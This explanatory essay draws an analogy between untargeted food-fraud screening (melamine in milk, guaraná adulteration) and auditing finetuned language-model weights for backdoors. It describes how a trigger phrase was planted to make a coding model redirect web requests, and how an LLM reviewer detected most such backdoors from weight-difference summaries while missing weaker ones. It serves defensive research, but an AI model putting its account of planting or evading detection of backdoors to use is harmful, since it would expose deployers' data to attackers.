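# Untargeted screening from food fraud detection applied to auditing AI model weights

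## How untargeted food screening works, and the model-auditing problem it is compared with

Untargeted screening tests food for fraud without specifying beforehand what kind of fraud to look for. A laboratory measures many authentic samples of a food, works out how much they vary, and checks whether a suspect sample lies within that variation. Teams that deploy AI models have a similar problem. They often receive a language model that someone else has modified from an original they trust, and they must judge whether the modification is normal without a list of harmful changes to look for.

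### Targeted and untargeted tests

A working group of the Codex Alimentarius, the international food-standards body, defines food fraud as deliberate deception about the integrity of food to gain an undue advantage (cited in Amaral, 2021, *Target and Non-Target Approaches for Food Authenticity and Traceability*). Examples include diluting a product and lying about where it comes from. A food is authentic when its characteristics match its seller's claims.

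Most tests for food fraud are targeted, meaning that the analyst chooses a substance or marker in advance and measures it. *Food Authenticity Testing Part 1* (2024), a statement by the Institute of Food Science & Technology (IFST), gives the examples of chicory in soluble coffee and of melamine, a nitrogen-rich chemical that makes milk powder seem to contain more protein. Targeted tests tend to be much more sensitive than untargeted ones because the analyst can tune the instrument to one substance. However, they miss adulterants that the analyst didn't look for, and fraudsters know which ones laboratories test for. Moore (2016), in *Standardization of Non-Targeted Approaches for Food Fraud Detection*, described how criminals repeatedly design adulterants around the existing checks and the industry responds with new tests. To get ahead of the criminals, Moore, who worked for the US Pharmacopeia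 (USP), which sets standards for food ingredients, proposed defining very carefully what should be in the food and then excluding whatever deviates significantly from that.

An untargeted method starts with a broad measurement. The laboratory might record how strongly a powder absorbs infrared light at many wavelengths, or how its molecules respond to radio waves in a magnetic field (nuclear magnetic resonance, NMR). The whole record is the sample's fingerprint, and the laboratory can use it without knowing which compound causes which peak. *Essential terminology and considerations for validation of non-targeted methods* (Nichani, Uhlig and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a fingerprint from a profile, which lists the amounts of known substances.

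The laboratory next needs a reference set, which consists of the fingerprints of samples whose authenticity it has established. If a fingerprint consists of several thousand numbers, each sample is a point in a space with several thousand axes, and the authentic samples form a cloud. Many of the numbers rise and fall together, so a few directions can usually describe most of the cloud's spread. A description based only on authentic samples is called a one-class model. For a new sample, the laboratory computes an anomaly score, which measures how far the sample lies from the cloud, and compares it with a threshold fixed in advance. The sample is judged typical if its score is below the threshold and atypical if its score is above it. USP's *Guidance on Developing and Validating Non-Targeted Methods for Adulteration Detection*, which sets out this procedure, allows only these two verdicts.

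Nichani and colleagues quote a USP definition under which a truly untargeted method is "largely theoretical" and most practical methods are semi-targeted. This makes sense, since the choice of instrument limits which adulterants a method can detect.

A laboratory can also build a two-class model from a reference database of authentic and adulterated samples. Nichani and colleagues use the example of olive oil cut with seed oil. A two-class model typically catches more of the fraud it was built for, but someone has to know about the fraud and collect samples of it, which are harder to get than authentic ones.

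An "atypical" result does not by itself show that a food has been adulterated. De Andrade, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Analytical Workflow for Tracing Synthetic Caffeine Adulteration in Amazonian Guaraná*, studied the powdered seeds of guaraná, a caffeine-rich Brazilian plant, which fraudsters stretch with cheap synthetic caffeine. They took 40 authentic samples from three farms in the municipality of Maués and built a one-class model from their NMR fingerprints, each made up of 6,891 numbers. The model classed all 18 guaraná powders they bought in local markets as atypical. But a second model, which estimates synthetic caffeine content, gave most of the 18 values close to zero and only three values above 1%. The market powders may have come from another region or been made from seeds roasted differently. The researchers say that only an independent analysis, for instance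 of isotope ratios, could settle the matter.

### Two error rates and a word with two meanings

A good screening method has a high detection rate, which is the share of adulterated samples it flags, and a low false-positive rate, which is the share of authentic samples it flags. A stricter threshold draws a tighter boundary around the authentic samples, which raises both rates. Nichani and colleagues advise keeping misses low when the method is a first screen and keeping false positives low when it is used to confirm a suspicion.

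The food literature uses the word "sensitivity" in two ways. In USP's usage, sensitivity is the detection rate, the share of adulterated samples that a method correctly calls atypical, and specificity is the share of acceptable samples that it correctly calls typical. Researchers who build one-class models mostly use the two words the other way round, because they treat the authentic class as the "positive" one. *Non-Targeted Detection of Adulterants in Almond Powder Using Spectroscopic Techniques* (Faqeerzada, Lohumi and colleagues, 2020) defines sensitivity as the share of pure samples that the model accepts. The guaraná study does the same, so its 100% sensitivity means that the model rejected no authentic powder.

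Confusing the two sets of definitions can change a reader's opinion of a method. Nichani and colleagues give the example of a honey test with a claimed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%. Under USP's definitions, the test catches 90 of 100 adulterated honeys and wrongly flags 5 of 100 genuine ones. Under the class-modelling definitions, it catches 95 and wrongly flags 10. In 2016, Moore listed this confusion among the obstacles to standardisation.

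*Preliminary Assessment of Parmigiano Reggiano Authenticity by Handheld Raman Spectroscopy* points out that with authentic cheese alone, a researcher can estimate only how often the model accepts authentic cheese. Estimating a detection rate requires adulterated samples, and these contain adulterants that somebody thought of. So every published detection rate for an "unknown" adulterant is a rate for known ones that the researchers kept out of the model. In the guaraná study, all 120 adulterated samples contained added caffeine, from 1% to 10% by weight, and one of the 1% samples passed as authentic.

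### Weights, updates and backdoors

A language model reads text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these scores from the text and its weights, a large, fixed collection of numbers, most of which are arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, has 268 million weights. Training determines their values. Finetuning is further training on a smaller body of examples, for instance to make a general model better at writing a certain kind of code.

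Many teams get their finetuned models from others, either by paying a contractor or by downloading them from a public hub. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) uses "base model" for the model the team already trusts and "update" for the finetuned version the supplier delivers. The weight difference is the update's weights minus the base model's, calculated matrix by matrix.

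An update can be a full finetune or a LoRA adapter. In a full finetune, the supplier retrains all or nearly all of the model's weights. A LoRA adapter leaves those weights unchanged and adds the product of two smaller matrices to some of the weight matrices. If W is a matrix of the base model, the adapted model uses W + BA in its place, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide (a fixed scaling factor is omitted here). If W is 640 by 640, it contains 409,600 numbers, but with eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the supplier trains only 10,240. The weight difference for this matrix is BA.

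A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the input activates. Bulut planted one in copies of the 270M model by finetuning them on ordinary programming tasks, some of which included a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial." Only in those tasks, the example answer sent its web request to a host ending in .invalid instead of the one ending in .test that the task named. The finished model redirected the request when the phrase appeared and otherwise wrote correct code. In a working coding assistant, such a redirect could send a company's data to an attacker. The supplier may not be responsible, because an outsider could have added the poisoned examples to the supplier's data.

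The obvious defence, trying the model on many prompts and reading its answers, shows only how it behaves on those prompts. Gemma's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, which allows about 18 quadrillion three-token sequences. Testing a million per second would take about 570 years. Attackers will tend to choose readable phrases, which narrows the search, but the tester does not know by how much, or how long the trigger is. This problem applies to tests that look only at finished answers. Bulut also compared the probabilities that the base model and the update gave each token on ordinary tasks, and this exposed most of the backdoors without the trigger.

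Auditors can also examine the weights, because whatever produces the hidden behaviour is in the file even if the trigger never appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US government research programme on backdoors, describes both local and global changes in a backdoored model's weights. It reports that the form of these changes varies with the task and architecture, so there is no single mark to look for.

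The information available to the auditor also varies. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) assumes a defender who receives an adapter from a third party and has its weights, but neither the training data nor the trigger. Bulut notes that the detector learned from adapters labelled as backdoored or clean, which makes it a two-class model in food-screening terms. A team with no backdoored examples is in the one-class position. It can only produce clean finetunes of its own base model, which Bulut calls reference updates, and see how they vary.

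### How the two problems correspond

No published work seems to apply the methods of untargeted food screening to model weights, so the comparison in the table is new. The closest comparison is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which draws on the history of food safety, including the Chinese melamine scandal, but is about how outsiders should assess AI companies. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) uses a similar technique but doesn't mention food. It trains a set of face-recognition networks on clean data, models the distribution of their weights, and treats a network that fits this distribution badly as backdoored. The method caught every backdoored network in the paper's tests without needing backdoored examples. Similar success isn't guaranteed elsewhere, as Bulut mentions an earlier detector, trained only on the outputs of clean models, that worked on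 some tasks and failed on others.

| Food testing | Model auditing | Part it plays in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic sample | Clean finetune | Shows what is normal |
| Spectrum | Weight difference | Serves as the fingerprint |
| Season or region | Training recipe | Causes harmless variation |
| Adulterant | Backdoor | Should not be there, and nobody knows its form |

The third row causes most of the difficulty. Authentic food varies for reasons unrelated to fraud. IFST warns that a change in cattle feed might profoundly alter the pattern of fats that a laboratory uses to identify the breed. The authentic guaraná samples from one farm formed a separate group. Finetunes vary too. Two runs on the same clean data produce different weights if the examples arrive in a different order, and the recipe (how much data, which data, how large a step the training takes each time) probably matters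 more. Bulut made the reference updates with the same training settings as the updates under review, and did not test cases where the supplier's settings differ. A team that has to guess the supplier's recipe is rather like a laboratory that knows only guaraná from Maués.

The last row is the loosest match. An adulterant is a material that makes up some percentage of the sample. Bulut's poisoned examples made up between 4% and 22% of the finetuning data, but that percentage does not measure the backdoor's share of the weight difference.

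Another parallel, not shown in the table, is that whether food is authentic depends on what the seller claims about it, and whether an update is acceptable depends on what the team ordered. A company moving its servers to a new domain may well ask its supplier for a model that rewrites host names, but the same change would be a backdoor if nobody had asked for it.

### When an exact check is enough

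The first large difference between the two fields is that a food sample never matches its reference exactly, whereas a copy of a model file can match the original in every bit. Faqeerzada and colleagues note that even two spectra of the same powder, taken at different times, can differ if the powder is uneven. Food laboratories therefore always have to decide how close a match is close enough.

Two model files can be checked for differences by comparing their cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file; with SHA-256, a common standard, it is 256 bits long however large the file is. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and there is no published way to construct a different file with the same hash. The hash has to come from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace the model on a download page can usually replace the hash next to it.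 Digital signatures address this problem. The Open Source Security Foundation has a format for signing models that lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list. In IBM's *signature verification* instructions for its Granite models, the user only has to download the files and run one command to check them against IBM's signing identity.

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the key holder signed, but it doesn't show what the model does. Google (2023) argued that signing would make attacks like PoisonGPT, a doctored copy of an open model that researchers placed on a public hub as a demonstration, detectable because a tampered model would either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. Google also conceded that signing cannot answer every question about a model. For example, a supplier who has unknowingly trained on poisoned examples will sign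 the backdoored weights in good faith, and the signature will be valid.

Suppliers could also sign statements about the training, such as which data and code they used. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that such claims are rarely bound cryptographically to the model files they describe. Binding them would make it harder to lie about the data, but would not help with a poisoned data set that everyone involved believes to be clean.

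Comparing an updated model's hash with the base model's can't distinguish a clean finetune from a backdoored one. The supplier was supposed to change the weights, so the hashes differ in both cases, and the difference between them doesn't reflect how much the weights changed or in what way. Models also change legitimately in ways other than finetuning. Cisco lists several, including merging models and quantizing them (storing the weights at lower precision), and notes that the link between each new version and its parent is often poorly documented.

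So screening is necessary only for models that were meant to change, and even in those the team can check some of the weights by exact comparison. With a LoRA adapter, the team can keep its own verified copy of the base model and examine only the added matrices. In Bulut's full finetunes, the table of token vectors was supposed to stay fixed, and the script that analyses an update stops if that table has changed. That check covers 168 million of the 268 million weights. Nearly all of the remaining 100 million could change in every update, clean or backdoored, so the team needs to know what a normal change to them looks like.

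## Milk after melamine: building a reference set for unknown adulterants

Dairy companies have had to work out how milk normally varies. Their interest grew after 2008, when a fraud that the standard protein test could not detect made hundreds of thousands of children ill.

In the standard protein test, named after the chemist Johan Kjeldahl, the analyst breaks the sample down in acid, measures the nitrogen, and multiplies by a fixed factor (6.38 for milk) to estimate the protein. This works as long as nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein. Moore, DeVries and colleagues (2010), in *Total Protein Methods and Their Potential Utility*, pointed out that neither this test nor its main alternative, which burns the sample, can tell protein from other sources of nitrogen. Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is 67% nitrogen by mass, so the test counts each gram of it as about 4.3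 grams of protein. If a trader adds one part water to nine parts milk containing 3.3% protein, less than a gram of melamine per kilogram restores the original reading.

People at Chinese milk-collecting stations added melamine to milk on a large scale. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) reports that the Chinese health ministry had counted 294,000 affected children by December 2008, of whom 51,900 went to hospital and six died. Many of the affected children had kidney stones. Investigators found melamine in the infant formula of 22 manufacturers, and contaminated products reached 47 countries.

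Kunzelmann, Winter and colleagues (2018) note in *Non-targeted analysis of unexpected food contaminants using LC-HRMS* that routine food-safety tests missed the melamine because it was not on the list of substances to look for. There had been a warning in 2007, when pet food containing melamine killed at least 1,000 cats and dogs in the United States. The International Risk Governance Council's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010) also blames the strict, well-meant nutrition requirements that China set for formula after 13 babies died in 2004 from formula made of starch and sugar. Protein was expensive, and some producers looked for a cheaper way to reach the required protein reading.

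Laboratories soon had good tests for melamine. A USP official explained in AOCS's *Melamine analysis at the forefront* that the nitrogen test was harder to replace because the rules for trading protein name specific methods, generally Kjeldahl. A melamine test also can't detect other chemicals. USP's Jeffrey Moore told FoodNavigator-USA, in *USP seeks comments on non-targeted analytical methods guidance*, that the question then became "what about the next melamine".

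### USP's procedure and Fonterra's milk

USP chose the untargeted approach. In 2009 it asked an advisory group for a set of methods to protect skim milk powder, including against adulterants nobody had yet used. An early study persuaded USP that untargeted methods could help even with known adulterants. Moore reported that a model built from clean powder could detect melamine added to the milk before drying, in a series of samples containing 0.03% to 0.39% melamine.

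Ten experts began drafting general guidance in 2015, and it is now an appendix to USP's Food Chemicals Codex. The procedure has five steps: state what the method is for, build it from a reference set, apply it to a separate test set, evaluate its performance, and then monitor and maintain it. Moore illustrated them with the raw-milk screening at Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company that had owned 43% of Sanlu, the Chinese firm at the centre of the melamine scandal. The example shows how a working system fits the procedure, but it isn't an independent test, because Fonterra's Steve Holroyd chaired the group working on the guidance and USP fitted the steps to a system that Fonterra already had.

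The first step is to write an applicability statement, which specifies the food, the kind of adulteration the method should catch, at what level, and with what error rates. In Moore's example of what Fonterra's statement "might have read", the method would detect nitrogen-rich compounds in raw liquid milk at levels that make the fraud worthwhile, such as 0.05% for melamine. Its detection rate would be 99% and its specificity 95% (a 5% false-positive rate).

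The level matters because an untargeted method can't detect arbitrarily small amounts of everything, but fraud for profit usually needs a fairly large dose. IFT's *Preventing the adulteration of food protein* gives the example of wheat gluten, where a fraudster would have to add 10% melamine to halve the cost. In milk with 3.3% protein, 0.05% melamine hides only about 6% added water, so a fraudster who stays below that level won't earn much.

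Fonterra built its reference set from about 10,000 milk samples that it had verified as unadulterated, from a wide variety of local suppliers. It measured how each sample absorbed infrared light. This was convenient because dairies already use infrared instruments to decide what to pay farmers, and a measurement takes seconds, according to Holroyd, Nieuwoudt and colleagues (2023) in *Current applications and challenges along the dairy food chain*.

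The model used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation among the spectra. A new spectrum can be unusual in two ways. It may contain the familiar patterns in unusual amounts, as when milk is exceptionally fatty, or it may have features that no mixture of those patterns can reproduce. The part that the patterns cannot reproduce is called the spectral residual. Fonterra used both kinds of information to draw a boundary around the authentic samples, and it could move that boundary if the model performed badly in use.

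The test set had about 50 further clean samples and about 50 spiked samples for each of 11 adulterants, or roughly 550 spiked samples in all. The clean test samples have to be new because a boundary drawn around 10,000 samples will fit those samples well.

The spiked samples also have to resemble what a fraudster would make. The US Food and Drug Administration, using a different optical technique on milk powder, could detect melamine down to 0.30% when it was mixed in wet, but only 0.50% when it was mixed in dry. Erasmus and van Ruth (2022), in *Key challenges and developments in non-targeted methods*, describe a similar problem with black pepper. Fraudsters add papaya seeds or spent pepper during industrial grinding, whereas researchers grind their samples with a knife mill and mix them in a mortar, so a method that detects adulteration in the lab samples may miss it in pepper adulterated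 by fraudsters.

Moore called the untargeted milk model on its own "promising" but gave no separate error rates for it. For untargeted and targeted tests combined, he reported a detection rate of 99.9% and a specificity of 99% (a 1% false-positive rate), both better than the target. These figures are hard to obtain from the test set he described, because one false alarm among 50 clean samples already gives a false-positive rate of 2%. They probably rest on additional data or on modelling.

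| Fonterra's raw-milk screening | Target | Untargeted and targeted tests combined |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 99.9% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |

It makes sense to combine the two kinds of test because targeted ones are more sensitive and untargeted ones can catch unlisted substances. Hansen and Holroyd also found the combination effective for milk in *Development and application of Fourier transform infrared spectroscopy* (2019). The instrument maker's own product sheet, FOSS's *Adulteration Screening Package* (2021), lists 16 targeted models and one untargeted model, and states that the untargeted one has a high detection limit. Because part of the 99.9% comes from targeted tests, it doesn't measure the chance of catching an unlisted adulterant.

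The last step is to interpret the results and maintain the method. Fonterra treats an alert as a reason to investigate, tracks how often alerts occur, and has a documented response to repeated alerts. If false alarms were independent, a 1% false-positive rate would give a clean supplier two alerts in a row only once in 10,000 pairs of tests. But they often aren't independent. For example, a farm with an unusual breed of cow may trigger an alert every time. A repeated alert therefore suggests a lasting cause, which could be either fraud or the breed of cow.

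### How a laboratory knows that its samples are authentic

This procedure depends on the reference samples being properly verified, but Moore's account doesn't explain how Fonterra verified its 10,000 samples. The obvious method is to run the usual tests and keep the samples that pass, but this can miss an unknown adulterant. In early 2008, milk with added melamine passed the protein test. A laboratory that had built its reference set from Chinese milk that passed would have treated melamine as a normal part of milk.

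Erasmus and van Ruth recommend taking samples directly from producers and criticise studies whose "authentic" samples come from supermarkets. They add that samples with a complete record of their origin are hard to get. Harnly (2013), in *Non-Targeted Detection of Botanical Adulteration*, advises defining "authentic" as tightly as possible, because a loose definition increases the variation in the model.

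Large dairies often can't trace every sample, so they use routine milk as their reference. *Non-targeted detection of food adulteration using an ensemble machine-learning model* (Chung, Tam and colleagues, 2022) used an archive of 65,632 samples from the Chinese company Mengniu. The main reason to trust these samples was that they had passed the company's quality check.

Spieß, de Peinder and van den Bijgaart (2021), in *Advances in Atypical FT-IR Milk Screening*, were more careful with routine milk from Dutch farms. They started with 354,537 spectra and removed samples with an extreme freezing point, which can be a sign of added water. They then built a model, removed the 0.1% of spectra with the highest anomaly scores, and repeated this once. The final reference set had 344,781 spectra, about 97% of the original.

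This kind of trimming works if bad samples are rare and look very different from the rest. Spieß and colleagues assumed that about one Dutch sample in a thousand was atypical, citing strict regulation and farm inspections. That assumption would have been badly wrong for Sanlu's powder. Gossner and colleagues cite a study that found melamine in 93% of 40 Sanlu powders collected at random from children's homes.

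A calculation shows how much contamination a reference set can tolerate. Suppose a measurement has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in authentic milk, and the laboratory flags anything more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. An adulterant shifts the measurement by 10, so it should be easy to catch. If a fraction p of the reference set contains this adulterant, the set's mean becomes 10p and its variance 1 + 100p(1 − p).

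| Share of reference set adulterated | Standard deviation of the set | Distance of an adulterated sample from the mean, in standard deviations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 10.0 | Atypical |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.00 | 9.9 | Atypical |
| 1 in 100 | 1.41 | 7.0 | Atypical |
| 1 in 10 | 3.16 | 2.8 | Typical |

One adulterated sample among Fonterra's 10,000 would therefore make almost no difference. If one in ten were adulterated, the adulterant would pass as typical. Removing the top 0.1% twice would not help much, because it would remove at most a fiftieth of the adulterated samples. A single adulterated sample has more effect in a small reference set. In a set of 40, it raises the standard deviation to 1.85, and a milder adulteration that shifts the measurement by 5 would then pass as typical.

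The problem can be worse in real spectra because they have many dimensions. If enough samples contain the same adulterant, its spectrum may become one of the model's principal components. The model can then reproduce the adulterant's features, which shrinks the residual that should have revealed them.

### Covering normal variation, and keeping up with it

A reference set of authentic samples can still be poor if the samples are too alike. Erasmus and van Ruth advise at least 200 samples per class for this kind of optical method, and warn against pseudo-replicates, which are samples that look independent but share a source. For example, a hundred bottles of milk from one tank provide information about only that tank.

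Spieß and colleagues drew up to 15,000 spectra from every month of 2018 and 2019 so that each season appeared twice. They left out farms delivering milk from Jersey cows, which is richer in fat and protein, and checked that their four instruments did not produce separate groups of spectra. When they applied the model to all 5.8 million of their spectra, some harmless variation still stood out. One group of atypical samples came mostly from April and May, when cows move from silage to fresh grass. Most Dutch farms make this change, so the model already allowed for it, but the milk may have changed unusually abruptly on some farms.

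In another group, more than 99% of the spectra came from two consecutive days, and all but two came from the same instrument. That instrument had probably developed a temporary fault, and the group had nothing to do with the milk. The reference set reflects both the milk and the measuring equipment, so a change in either can produce an alert. Holroyd and colleagues studied the equipment separately by measuring a single milk sample every hour for a week, with a new sample each week for 207 weeks. They concluded that the instruments vary enough over time to affect predictions.

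Milk's composition also changes with the breed and with how recently the cows have calved, and Moore said that Fonterra was constantly updating its method for such reasons. A model that isn't updated can become less accurate. Chung and colleagues trained one on clean and adulterated milk from 2020, using routine measurements such as fat, protein and acidity. On other samples from 2020, it detected 93% of the adulterated milk and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the clean milk. On samples from 2021, it detected only 64% and wrongly flagged 5.7%, although the rise in false positives was not statistically significant.

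This was a two-class model, so the figures don't transfer directly to a model like Fonterra's. The milk may not have caused the drop, because the researchers say that differences between operators or machines could also explain it. The drop affects a laboratory using the model whatever the cause.

Chung and colleagues then tried to improve a related model by adding new training data. On a new batch of milk, the model detected only 5% of the samples spiked with salt or sodium hydroxide, neither of which was in its training data. After they added 45 sugar-spiked samples from the same batch to the training data, it detected 97%. False positives rose from 5% to 12%, possibly because all the new training samples were adulterated and the model partly learned to associate the batch with fraud. The researchers recommend training with known samples from the same year and batch as the samples being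 tested.

Each update is another chance for adulterated milk to enter the reference set. If a lab added every sample that the method classifies as typical, a supplier could gradually shift the boundary by increasing the adulteration slowly enough for every sample to pass. A safer policy is to verify new reference samples as carefully as the original ones, which makes upkeep a permanent expense.

### What a library of clean finetunes would need

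A team auditing language models would need a library of clean finetunes of its base model, and the milk cases suggest what requirements that library should meet.

The team should know the origin of every reference finetune. It is better off than a dairy, because it can make the reference updates itself and record the data and every training setting. Collecting finetunes from a public hub and keeping those that behave well in tests would repeat the mistake of trusting milk that passed the protein test. Even updates made in-house could be contaminated if the team uses the supplier's training data to imitate the supplier closely. If that data contains the poisoned examples, every reference update trained on it could acquire the backdoor, and the delivered model would look typical. The team therefore needs data that it has written or inspected itself.

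The library should also cover the range of training recipes that honest suppliers use, because fifty finetunes on the same data in a different order are close to pseudo-replicates. But a library that covered every conceivable finetune would vary so much that a backdoored model could easily fall within its range. Harnly's advice about a tight definition applies here, so a library for one base model and one kind of job, such as writing Python code, is likely to be more useful than a general one.

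The applicability statement is harder to write for models than for milk. A milk fraudster has to add enough adulterant to make money, which gives the laboratory a level it must be able to detect. An attacker who plants a backdoor has no profit threshold to meet and needs only enough poisoned examples for the trigger to work. The team would have to plant backdoors of different strengths in its own test models to find out which ones it can detect.

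A reference set for model weights would also need different upkeep from one for milk. Stored weights don't spoil, and subtracting one set from another involves no instrument that can drift. But when the team moves to a new base model, the old weight differences may no longer show what is normal, and the team will probably have to train the reference updates again. Suppliers also change their training methods, usually without telling customers. A dairy might notice a gradual change in its milk from a slow rise in alerts over thousands of samples. A team that receives a few updates a year would have too few alerts to see a trend, so it would need to ask its suppliers what they had changed.

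## Clean finetunes as a reference set: an experiment on 1,520 updates

Part of Bulut's study, published in November 2026, is the closest existing counterpart to Fonterra's library of milk samples. Bulut made two sets of clean finetunes, of 22 and 30 models, to show how finetuning normally changes the weights of one base model. Bulut then made 1,520 more finetunes of that model, most of them clean, and measured how well a method that relies on the two sets could detect the backdoored ones.

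In the study's scenario, the team receives an update along with a brief, a few sentences on what the update is supposed to change. Under the standard brief, the update should improve code for web requests without changing "which hosts or paths requests go to". The team has to decide whether the update does anything security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover.

A fixed script first condenses the weight difference into one page of text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that Bulut calls the reviewer, then reads this page together with the brief and six ordinary coding tasks with reference answers. It replies with up to three findings and a probability that the update does something security-relevant outside the brief. A probability above 50% counts as a flag. The reviewer has no tools and can't run or inspect either model.

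### The test updates and the reference updates

Bulut made the base model by finetuning Gemma 3 270M to write code. The updates come from a second round of finetuning, on 600 web-request tasks and between 300 and 4,800 general programming examples. A third of the web tasks contained the phrase that triggers the backdoor in backdoored updates, another third contained a different phrase, and the rest contained neither. In the clean updates, every answer used the host that the task named.

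The clean updates had therefore seen the trigger phrase too, which makes them a fairer comparison than finetunes on unrelated data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) show why such controls matter in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted several backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights and trained a control for each one on the same prompts but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In the LoRA version, their weight comparisons ranked words about refusal as high for the control as for the backdoored model. Without the control, this ranking would have looked like a detection, but it only showed that the finetuning had something to do with refusals.

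Bulut checked what each update had learned before screening it. To pass, a backdoored update had to follow its hidden rule on at least 95% of new prompts with the trigger and on at most 2% of other prompts. Of the 48 updates with the main backdoor, which changes the ending of a host name from .test to .invalid, 47 passed. Food laboratories similarly confirm that a spiked sample contains the adulterant.

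The reference updates only had to be clean, so they needed no such spiking. All the web-request answers come from twelve templates, or fixed forms of code, and the reference updates cover all twelve. Most test updates were trained on only six of them, and the six example tasks the page relies on come from the other six. This split makes sense because a team usually won't know which tasks its supplier trained on.

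At this scale, building a reference set takes little compute. Finetuning and checking all 1,520 test updates took 38.5 hours on one workstation, or about a minute and a half each, so another 52 would take less than an hour and a half. Larger models would need far more compute. Fonterra had far more reference samples than clean test samples, while Bulut used only 22 or 30 references and 320 clean updates in the main test of false positives.

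### From a weight difference to one page

A full finetune can change about 100 million weights, so the script uses the model's own vocabulary to express the change in readable terms. While Gemma processes a text, it keeps an internal state of 640 numbers at each position, and every layer adds something to that state. At the end, the model compares the state with a stored vector for each of its 262,144 tokens and gives better matches higher scores. The script can score anything a layer adds to the state in the same way, which shows which tokens the addition favours.

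The page has two tables of 40 rows. For one of them, the script takes every matrix that adds to the state and computes its weight difference, ΔW. It then applies singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the matrix's input, u is the direction the matrix adds to the state when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength. This is closely related to the principal component analysis that Fonterra used, except that Fonterra found patterns across thousands of milk samples and this script finds them within a single update. The script keeps the 16 strongest directions u per matrix. With the changes to some individual neurons, this gives 2,304 directions for the whole model.

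The script scores each direction against the vocabulary and records the ten best-matching tokens. A token ranks lower in the table if it also appears in many of the 30 reference updates. In one backdoored update, the top-ranked token was "invalid". It was among the ten best matches for 20 directions, in layers 11 to 17, and appeared in none of the reference updates.

This table has two weaknesses. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves ΔW unchanged, so a row can't show whether the update makes "invalid" more or less likely. The 16 directions also leave out most of the change. In the three updates Bulut checked, they held only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to one important matrix in a typical layer.

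The other table therefore examines a single component in full. This is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of the last layer, which processes each position in the text separately and adds its output to the state just before the model scores the tokens. The script proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the 115 different tokens that occur in the reference answers to the six example tasks.
2. It feeds the stored vector of each of these tokens into the last MLP, once with the base model's weights and once with the update's.
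3. It subtracts the base model's output from the update's and scores the difference against the whole vocabulary.
4. It standardises the scores, so that a score of 5 means five standard deviations above the average token, and lists the five highest.

In the same backdoored update, the row for "test" lists "invalid" with a score of 9.0, followed by four other spellings of "invalid", such as "Invalid". Gemma uses the same vectors to read and write tokens, so its internal state resembles the vector for "test" when it is about to write "test", as it does at the end of every host name in the example tasks. The row therefore suggests that the update pushes the model towards "invalid" where the base model would end a host name with "test". The script found this without running any text through the model, but it can't show the trigger because it examines tokens one at a time, without the context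 in which the change takes effect.

Clean finetuning also changes the last MLP, so a score of 9.0 means little by itself. For the highest-scoring token in each row, the page gives two comparisons with the 22 reference updates. One is a count of how many of them have the same token among their top five, which for "invalid" at "test" is 0 of 22. The other is a number called out:

out = (z − m) / s

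Here z is the token's score in the update under review, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of its scores at the same place in the reference updates. s has a minimum of 0.5 so that a very small spread doesn't inflate the result. For "invalid" at "test", out is 9.9, which an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.9, for example, would give.

### What the reviewer caught

Bulut designed the page on a separate development set and fixed the script, the prompt and the success criteria before building the test set. To succeed, the reviewer had to flag at least 75% of the backdoored updates and at most 9 of the 320 clean ones.

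It flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, a detection rate of 85%, and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of the 320 clean updates, or 2.2%, and the true rate of false positives is below 4.07% with 95% confidence. The cut-off hardly mattered, because none of these updates got a probability between 20% and 60%.

Weaker backdoors were harder to find. The reviewer flagged 15 of 16 updates when poisoned examples made up 22% of the finetuning data, but only 11 of 16 when they made up 4%. Six of the seven pages it missed listed "invalid", mostly in only one or two rows, and the reviewer gave those rows too little weight. In most of the false alarms, it thought an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", was replacing part of a path or host name. When it reviewed those seven clean updates again under a different brief, it still flagged five, so the false alarms came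 mostly from the page rather than from chance in a single reply.

To check that the reviewer was relying on the right evidence, Bulut removed the rows that show the redirect. The reviewer then flagged none of the 47 updates. When Bulut removed the same number of other rows, the reviewer flagged 41. The rows showing the redirect had a somewhat higher average out than the other removed rows, but it's hard to explain a gap this large that way.

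The page might also list any word that was common in the finetuning data, so Bulut made two more groups of 320 clean updates to test this. Their training answers contained .invalid hosts as often as a backdoored update's did, but the tasks openly asked for those hosts. In one group the requests could come with any phrase or none, and in the other they always came with the phrase that would have been the trigger. The reviewer flagged 2 updates in one group and 3 in the other.

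These numbers are less impressive than they sound, because only 2 of 736 pages listed "invalid", counting some extra updates of the same kinds. The base model could already write a .invalid host when a task asked for one (it did so in 300 of 300 trials), so it had nothing new to learn from the finetuning. The result shows that words which merely occur in training rarely appear on the page. The experiment did not test whether the reviewer could tell such a word from a hidden rule if both were on the page.

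### Why a large score was not enough

A food laboratory would normally reduce all this to one anomaly score and a threshold. Bulut also tried that, but it failed on the small model.

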